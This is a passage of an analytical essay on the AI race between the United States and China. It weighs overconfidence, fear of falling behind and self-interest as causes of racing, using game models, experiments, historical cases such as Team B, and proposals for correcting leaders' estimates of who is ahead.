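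Fear and overconfidence enter at different points in a model from the research organization RAND. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that two countries have the same information and perceptions. Each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace, and if either accelerates, both suffer a loss c from the added danger. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. Accelerating then gains it 24, which is 30% of the 80-point difference.

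If c is below 24, both countries accelerate. If c is 27, both can keep to the normal pace, provided that each trusts the other to do so. A country that wrongly thinks second place is worth nothing will estimate its gain from accelerating at 30 and race regardless. A country that overrates the effect of its own effort, and thinks it could raise its chance of winning to 90%, will also race because it will estimate its gain at 32. Exaggerated fear and overconfidence both lead to racing here, so an outsider who saw only the decision couldn't tell which error caused it.

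Roussel and colleagues also allow one state to be ahead. Each state can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause. A pause makes a state safer and slower, but it can still win. The model has four possible "worlds":

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Preemption:** both race.
- **Trust:** both will pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both will race.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

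The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. In the right-hand column, the leader is far enough ahead to have a 73% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Level states | One state ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 1 | Trust | Subversion |
| 2 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
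| 3 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Roussel and colleagues leave mistaken beliefs about the gap for future work, but their formulas show what such mistakes would do. Suppose the states are level, the harm from a catastrophe is set at 1, and each state wrongly thinks it is ahead by the amount in the right-hand column. Each will then pause, regardless of what it expects the other to do. If each instead wrongly thinks it is behind by that amount, both will race.

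Mutual optimism prevents a settlement in the bargaining models, but here it produces a pause. A state that feels safely ahead has less need to hurry, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Whether overconfidence about who leads causes racing therefore depends on the alternative to racing. Overconfidence makes a state less willing to accept a fixed share, but it can make a state more willing to slow down while it keeps competing.

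### Safe and unsafe choices in an experiment

People don't always behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online for a game in which each played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, which the players split if they tied.

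Unsafe choices also created a risk of a setback that would wipe out a winning or tied player's earnings. The risk increased the more often a player chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Two players who always chose Safe would split the prize without any risk. But in a nine-round game where the risk of a setback could reach 90%, a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who never did would win the whole prize with only a 10% risk.

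The experiment didn't support the hypotheses the researchers registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. Players' attitudes to risk, which were measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their decisions. The group with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later, seems to have chosen Unsafe somewhat more often, although one caption in the paper states the opposite.

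The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The main regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the simpler versions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 70%. The preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives an estimate less than half as large that narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

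The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han decided to examine race position after seeing their original hypotheses fail. In one full regression, players further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe (p = 0.048), but this result wasn't significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). It also applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again.

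A player who responds to an opponent's Unsafe move with another may be afraid of losing, but may also be retaliating or copying what seems to work. Fernández Domingos and Han compare the behavior to tit-for-tat, in which a player repeats the opponent's last move. The experiment doesn't count against overconfidence, because players could see exactly how far each company had got, which left little room for mistakes about who was ahead, and the analysis doesn't measure how likely they thought they were to win.

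Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which players act as governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI, is closer to real politics but harder to interpret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on three facilitators' impressions of 43 games. Races usually developed, and companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Even when players agreed to slow down, deception was common and trust was hard to establish. This sounds more like fear of falling behind than overconfidence, but nobody recorded how players rated their chances of winning, and players may have raced because they thought the game was about racing.

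### The German bomb and the missile gap

Two of the best-known American arms efforts began with fear of a rival that turned out to be much weaker than Americans thought. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the United States later built one in the Manhattan Project. German officials decided against an industrial-scale bomb program in 1942, and by late 1944 Allied investigators had found documents showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. In the late 1950s, fear of a "missile gap" led the United States to overestimate Soviet missile strength, and it built most of its own missiles after learning that it was ahead.

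Americans in both cases were too pessimistic about their relative position, which is the opposite of mutual optimism. But their fear didn't depend entirely on this mistake. A bomb in Hitler's hands would have been so terrible that even a 10% chance of it could have justified the Manhattan Project. The scientists who supported it in 1939 may have been right to do so, given what they knew.

Fear of Germany explains why the Manhattan Project began better than why it continued. At the end of 1944 the United States was still at war with Japan, was increasingly suspicious of the Soviet Union, and had already spent enormous sums on the project. A race that starts from fear can evidently continue after that fear fades, because people find new reasons to keep going.

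Two famous cases aren't enough to show that governments usually overrate their rivals, and the United States underrated the Soviet Union before Sputnik. Overrating and underrating rivals may have the same cause, since the officials in Friedman's survey tended to believe whichever statement they were asked about, whether it was reassuring or alarming.

The Manhattan Project has nonetheless become a model for AI. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. If they are right that China isn't yet racing to superintelligence, such a program would repeat the original's mistake of overestimating its rival, and perhaps persuade China to start racing.

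### Who gains from talk of a race

A third explanation is that people talk about a race because it gets them what they want. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes this case. Much of the article is based on research published in 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who collaborates with the article's author, and his colleagues. It recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

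In its 2025 proposals to the US government for a national AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every request, including one for looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the company's warning that China's Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests said it would let China take the lead.

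Companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on selling chips to China so that the United States would win. Nvidia, which makes the chips, said America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each company may have believed its own argument, but the race can't explain why they favored opposite policies.

This explanation is strongest if China isn't also racing to build AGI. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes earlier work by Ó hÉigeartaigh arguing that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. But several Chinese chief executives say they want to build AGI, and China promises in its latest five-year plan to "explore development paths" toward it.

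People who benefit from a belief may still hold it sincerely, and it may still be true. Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China believe what they say. Talk of a race could win contracts and lighter regulation only because officials were already worried or became worried. Axios reporters found that members of the Biden administration also kept bringing up China in private, which is better evidence of real fear than anything in a funding request.

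The explanation based on interests therefore accounts for companies' lobbying better than for governments' decisions. It also doesn't explain why companies race each other, since a company gains little from telling Washington that another American company might win.

### Winning by running, losing by pausing

A rival can be both confident of winning and afraid of falling behind. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues note, and has also said that the United States will stay ahead. Someone who believes both may expect to win by racing and to lose everything by pausing. OpenAI's warning about being overtaken also combines confidence with fear, since only a company that thinks it is ahead can worry about being overtaken.

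In such cases, a rival's choice depends on how much it thinks racing improves its chance of winning. Suppose two leaders must each choose between racing and going slowly. The winner has a 15% risk of losing control of the AI if it raced and a 5% risk if it went slowly. Suppose also that no settlement is available and that losing control of the AI is as bad as losing the race.

| | Chance of winning by racing | Chance of winning by going slowly | Chance of the prize by racing | Chance of the prize by going slowly |
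|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks speed is decisive | 75% | 20% | 64% | 19% |
| Thinks it will win anyway | 95% | 90% | 81% | 86% |

The leader who is more confident of winning should go slowly. The other leader should race, being fairly confident of winning by racing but afraid of losing by slowing down. A survey with only the question "Will your country win?" would therefore miss what drives the decision. It should also include a question about what would happen if the country slowed down.

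When a leader is both overconfident and afraid of falling behind, there may be no good answer to which of the two caused the race. If the leader would have been willing to settle with only one of them present, correcting either would have prevented the race, so the practical question is which would be easier to correct.

### Observations that would separate the motives

Overconfidence, fear and self-interest should still lead rivals to behave differently when circumstances change.

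| Observation | Overconfidence | Fear of falling behind | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands in talks | A large share of the gains | Inspections and guarantees | Few demands abroad, but requests for money or lighter rules at home |
| A reliable way to verify a pause | Still demands most of the prize | Settles for much less | Finds another objection |
| News that a rival is close | More willing to settle | Speeds up | Asks for more support |
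| News that it is far ahead | Demands a larger share | Eases off | Finds a new reason to continue |

Verification should be an especially good way to tell fear from overconfidence. Suppose a rival with logarithmic utility correctly gives itself a 50% chance of winning the 1,000 units, but thinks a settlement is only 50% likely to hold. If a broken settlement leaves it with the loser's single unit, it will accept nothing less than all 1,000 units. If inspections raise the chance that the settlement holds to 95%, it will accept 38 units. Even with those inspections, a rival that is 90% sure of winning will demand 695.

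A refusal to settle after verification wouldn't prove overconfidence, though. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, when the gain from accelerating exceeds the shared cost, a country that decides only once will accelerate even if it knows its rival won't. Verification helps in that case only if the countries decide repeatedly and can punish cheating later. Negotiators also exaggerate, so a demand for 695 units may be an opening bid.

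Rivals' responses to news have so far given mixed evidence. After Kimi K3 showed that Chinese developers were close behind, Washington debated how to compete harder, which fits fear of falling behind. Trump's refusal to slow down because the United States is far ahead doesn't fit, since a country driven by fear should relax when it has a big lead. The American missile buildup after 1961 doesn't fit either, and suggests that interests or momentum were driving it by then.

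The kind of regulation a company supports is a useful test of whether it races out of fear or overconfidence. A company that races out of fear should welcome rules that bind everyone, even if it would lose some of its lead. One that is sure of winning has less reason to want such rules, and if it is self-interested, it should prefer rules that mainly burden its competitors. Chief executives' support for *Pacing the Frontier* looks more like fear than overconfidence, but it required little of them, because the letter didn't ask them to slow down. Their response to a binding limit would be much better evidence.

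Researchers would also need to measure confidence early, because if the Rubicon theory is right, an executive's optimism after years of racing may result from the decision to race.

Experimenters could adapt the game designed by Fernández Domingos and Han to test the motives directly. They could hide part of the opponent's progress, ask players to estimate their chances of winning, and offer each pair an even split of the prize. The split would be binding for some pairs, chosen at random, while in the other pairs either player could secretly break it. If fear is the main cause of racing, most players should accept the split when it is binding and refuse it when it is breakable. If overconfidence is the main cause, many should refuse it in both cases, and the two players' estimates of their own chances should add up to well over 100%.

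## Methods for correcting judgments of relative AI strength

Psychologists have tested several ways of correcting overconfidence, some of them on litigants. Litigants are like racing rivals in that they can settle or fight, and each side tends to expect the judge to agree with it.

### Arguing against one's own side

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident. One student in each pair played the injured rider, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. They had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and each lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes of delay. If they failed, the driver had to pay an award that the researchers had already fixed but not revealed. Before negotiating, students in randomly chosen pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own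 case.

| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs that listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a settlement | 65% | 96% |
| Gap between the two sides' predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Combined legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The effect is very large, although the sample is small. Nine of the 26 ordinary pairs failed to settle, compared with one of the other 23. This is better evidence than the wargames that optimism itself prevents settlements, because the researchers randomly chose whose beliefs to change. But listing weaknesses may also have made the students more conciliatory.

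In the team's earlier research, telling litigants about the bias did nothing. They expected their opponents to have it but thought they themselves were immune. Some other warnings have worked, such as Friedman's two-minute training for security officials. Harvard Magazine describes an experiment in which a warning about overconfidence helped negotiators. In another experiment it describes, warning people about the tendency to blame behavior on character instead of circumstances made that tendency stronger. Perhaps people find it easier to accept that they are too certain than that they favor their own side.

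*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) used the same accident with 468 law students, who played the two sides' lawyers. Without a prompt to list weaknesses, the rider's lawyers predicted awards about $8,000 higher than the driver's lawyers did, a marginally significant difference. The prompt eliminated that gap, but the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement were about $16,000 apart with or without it. Two AI developers might likewise come to agree about who is ahead and still disagree about what share each deserves.

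*Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, 2010) found that lawyers were no less confident when they first had to list reasons why they might fail. The study covered 481 American lawyers with cases they expected to go to trial. Each set a minimum goal for the case and estimated the probability of achieving it. Their average estimate was 64.3%, whether or not they had listed reasons first, but only 57% achieved their goals. Lawyers with more than ten years of experience were no better calibrated than the rest.

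The lawyers may have resisted because they were judging their own cases rather than ones a researcher had assigned. AI executives and officials have an even greater stake in the answer, so they would probably respond more like the lawyers.

Most of the reasons the lawyers gave concerned the facts of the case, the judge and jury, or the witnesses. Only about 3% concerned the skill or preparation of the lawyers on either side. An AI company that listed its weaknesses might similarly write about chip shortages and delays and forget that its rivals have excellent engineers. It would probably do better to have someone argue the rival's case in full, including why the rival could win, what it may be hiding, and what it would say about the company's own evidence.

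### Training forecasters and keeping score

The Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers and volunteer forecasters, competed in tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Each year the forecasters chose which of 100 to 150 questions to answer, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group of forecasters less than an hour of training in looking for comparison classes (similar past cases), averaging independent estimates and watching for common biases.

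Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that training improved forecasters' accuracy by 6 to 12% in all four years of the project. The project used a version of the Brier score, on which lower is better, that gives 0.5 to someone who always answers 50%, twice the figure on Friedman's version. In the first year, untrained forecasters averaged 0.42 and trained ones 0.38. The gain was small, but it took few resources to achieve and lasted through months of forecasting. The analysis covered only people who had answered more than 30 questions, so it provides little evidence of how training would affect a busy minister.

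In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts based on comparison classes were more accurate, while those based on "other perspectives" were less accurate than average. This is weak evidence against the advice to argue the rival's case, although forecasters may have turned to other perspectives when they were already stuck.

All the forecasters could see their own scores, but untrained people who returned for another year did no better than untrained newcomers. So keeping score may not teach people much by itself, but it does show whose estimates to trust. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* reports that accuracy also improved when forecasters worked in teams and when the researchers grouped the top 2% of forecasters together. A government could do the same with analysts of foreign AI if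 it asked them enough short-term questions to tell skill from luck.

Scores also prevent people from rewriting their forecasts afterward. When the lawyers in Goodman-Delahunty's study described how their cases had ended, 66% said they had achieved their minimum goal, but only 57% had. By their own accounts, they had not been overconfident. An official who predicted a "commanding lead" could make the same mistake even more easily, because the phrase doesn't specify a number of months.

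### Telling people the facts

In 2021 the political scientist Haifeng Huang asked 2,545 people in China to guess the results of six opinion polls about their country, such as the percentage of people in rich countries who viewed China favorably. Their guesses were too high by an average of 34 percentage points. Huang then told a random half of them the real figures.

Two to four weeks later, Huang asked the same questions. Respondents who had seen the real figures overestimated by 13 points, while the others still overestimated by almost 35. The correction also lowered respondents' ratings of China's situation and political system by about five points on a 100-point scale, and their expectations of its success abroad by about six. These effects had barely faded by the second survey. People who had overestimated on every question changed their minds about as much as the rest.

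This shows that national overconfidence can be corrected, but the finding has two limits when applied to an AI race. Huang could correct people because each question had a known answer, whereas nobody yet knows who will win the AI race. The correction also had little effect on which policies people wanted, apart from an initial drop in support for aggressive diplomacy. Officials could accept that their country's lead is smaller than they thought and still want to race.

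One possible method is to tell officials how accurate earlier estimates of the AI lead turned out to be. A neutral party could also privately collect each side's estimate of its own chance of winning and tell both sides the total. If the two estimates added up to 150%, each side would learn that at least one was badly wrong, though each might assume it was the other side's.

### A claimed nine-month lead

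Suppose an American official says in December 2026 that American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, with a margin of error (one standard deviation) of four months. If the lead lasts and whoever is ahead at the finish wins, the United States has a 99% chance of winning. With logarithmic utility, the official should demand 919 of the 1,000 units in the earlier example.

The trials suggest a procedure for checking this claim:

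1. Turn it into forecasts that someone can score. If the lead really is nine months and doesn't change, a Chinese model should match Claude Fable 5.2's November score of 174 on Epoch's index around August 2027. The official's figures imply a 50% chance of this by August and a 23% chance by May.
2. Let someone else choose the measures, before the next results arrive. As Dunning and colleagues found, writing down one's own criteria in advance isn't enough.
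3. Start from the base rate, meaning how often similar claims have been right. This requires a list of all dated claims to lead, not just famous mistakes like the missile gap. A rough substitute is the average gap that Epoch measured from 2023 to 2025, which was seven months. Averaging that with the official's nine gives eight.
4. Argue the rival's case. Chinese developers may have strong unreleased models or rent more chips abroad than Americans realize. The official should also consider why the lead might be larger than it looks. Suppose the result is to take off another month, leaving seven.
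5. Ask outside evaluators to check the estimate and its margin of error. Suppose they point out that the lead could change considerably before the race ends, and widen the margin from four months to seven.

The last two adjustments are invented, but they show how much each kind of correction can matter.

| Estimated lead | Margin of error | Chance of winning | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
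| 9 months | 4 months | 99% | 919 |
| 7 months | 4 months | 96% | 758 |
| 9 months | 7 months | 90% | 504 |
| 7 months | 7 months | 84% | 334 |

The official would reject an even split after either correction alone but accept it after both. Widening the margin of error makes more difference here than shortening the lead, so a procedure that only checked the size of the lead would leave the bigger mistake uncorrected. With square-root utility, the official would reject an even split in all four rows.

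The same corrections would raise a Chinese official's estimate of China's chance of winning from 1% to 16%, if that official had accepted the original figures. But with logarithmic utility, the official's demand would rise only from about 1 unit to 3, so a deal would become much easier overall.

### Team B

Governments sometimes ask a second team to challenge their estimates. A red team, for example, argues an opponent's side or looks for flaws in a plan. The best-known exercise in competing analysis took place in 1976, when outside experts known as Team B reviewed American intelligence about the Soviet Union.

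According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the exercise began because a presidential advisory board thought the official estimates understated the progress of Soviet weapons. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted the board's proposal, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to let three outside panels examine the same data as the government's analysts. Two panels studied technical questions and one Soviet objectives.

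The committee thought the technical panels were useful, with real give-and-take between the two sides. But it found the panel on objectives "so structured that the outcome of the exercise was predetermined", because its members represented only part of the range of expert opinion. The intelligence agencies also sent fairly junior analysts to debate famous outsiders, and someone leaked a one-sided account to the press. Senator Gary Hart went further, calling the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker.

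The committee didn't judge whose estimates were right. Later evidence largely contradicted Team B, which had described the Soviet economy as large and growing and expected a rapid military expansion. Raymond Garthoff, a scholar quoted in the online article *Team B*, concluded that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms... proved to be wrong." Team B still has defenders, and the introduction to the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing bad habits such as mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as we do. Team B's advice about method could be sound even though its forecasts were poor.

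A procedure designed to prevent complacency can therefore exaggerate a threat even if nobody is biased. Suppose two teams independently estimate how far behind a rival is, and each is right on average, with a standard deviation of three months. If the government always believes whichever team thinks the rival is closer, it will underestimate the lead by an average of 1.7 months.

Exaggerating a rival's strength might make a government more willing to accept a share, but if no reliable settlement is available, it could persuade the government to speed up. A fairer exercise would have one team argue that the rival is stronger than the official estimate and another that it is weaker. Someone with no preferred answer would choose the members, and the government would keep both teams' forecasts and score them later. The Senate committee advised using outside critics with a broad range of views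 and stating openly where they disagree and why.

### What people have tried on AI

None of these trials asked anyone to judge who leads in AI. The evidence for listing weaknesses comes from lawsuits, and the evidence for comparison classes comes from general questions about world events. Team B is a good warning about red teams, but it had no control group, so we can't infer from it how often they help.

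People already use some of the other methods on AI, but not in experiments that show whether they improve judgment. Todd has scored forecasts of AI progress, as have Lifland and Kokotajlo, but those forecasts were mostly about how fast the technology would advance, not who would win. CAISI is an outside evaluator of DeepSeek and chose its tests before seeing the results, but it belongs to the American government, so Chinese officials have an obvious reason to distrust it.

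AI might help correct these judgments. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, Qureshi proposes AI systems that forecast events, check facts, find agreements the parties would accept, and monitor whether they keep them. Qureshi admits that the field is immature and that some of these tools could help one group gain an advantage over others. Rivals would also need to agree on whose AI to use, which could be awkward if one of them owned the best system.

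A direct trial would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could have a random half of a group of analysts argue the other country's case, then ask all of them for the probability that a Chinese model will reach a given score by a given date. With several dozen such questions, they could find out within a year whether the exercise had made the analysts more accurate or merely more pessimistic.

### When the lead turns out to be real

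An accurate estimate may encourage a leader to race instead of restraining it. Suppose an American company thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and learns that the true figure is 95%. With logarithmic utility, the smallest share it would accept rises from 63 units to 708, so it will no longer accept an even split.

A settlement is still possible if the rival also believes the new figure, because a rival with a 5% chance of winning would accept almost any deal. But the deal would be very unequal, and the weaker side might refuse it as unfair or suspect the evaluators of cheating. If no settlement is available, the effect of revealing who is ahead depends on how close the rivals are, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

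Rivals could reduce this problem by agreeing on shares before they find out who is ahead. While each thinks its chance of winning is about 50%, both would gladly accept an even split. Once the evaluators report, the leader will want to renegotiate, so the agreement has to be binding before the evaluation starts. People buy insurance before a medical test for the same reason.

Correcting only one side's estimate can also weaken that side's bargaining position. If two rivals are each 90% sure of winning and one lowers its estimate to 50%, that rival will accept as little as 32 units, which makes a deal possible. But if the other side finds out, it can demand nearly everything. A government therefore has reason to keep a corrected estimate secret or to insist that both sides go through the same process.

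### Leaders who prefer not to know

Some leaders benefit from being overconfident, or at least from sounding it. A chief executive who tells investors that the company has a 30% chance of winning may raise less money than a rival who claims 90%. Goodman-Delahunty suggests that lawyers' need to appear confident may keep them overconfident throughout their careers. Even in a confidential study, 78 of the lawyers contacted refused to state a goal or a probability, and 18 of those who were asked why they might fail gave no reasons.

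Leaders can also commission a review to get the answer they want, as critics of the advisory board said it did with Team B. Better methods can't prevent this if the leader chooses the reviewers and decides whether to use their findings. Company boards, large investors and legislatures could help by requiring regular estimates and having an independent office score them.

Publishing the estimates would make them harder to ignore, but officials might then write whatever looked patriotic or safe instead of what they believed. It would probably be better to collect the estimates anonymously and publish only the scores. That still wouldn't force a leader to act on them, just as the people Huang corrected mostly kept their old views about policy.

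Goodman-Delahunty recommends another approach, early neutral evaluation, in which a neutral expert assesses a case before both sides have spent too much on it. Lawyers in a California program reported that the evaluation changed their initial assessments. AI rivals would have to give such an evaluator access to their secrets. Qureshi mentions tools that might make this easier by letting each side check specific facts about the other without seeing everything else.
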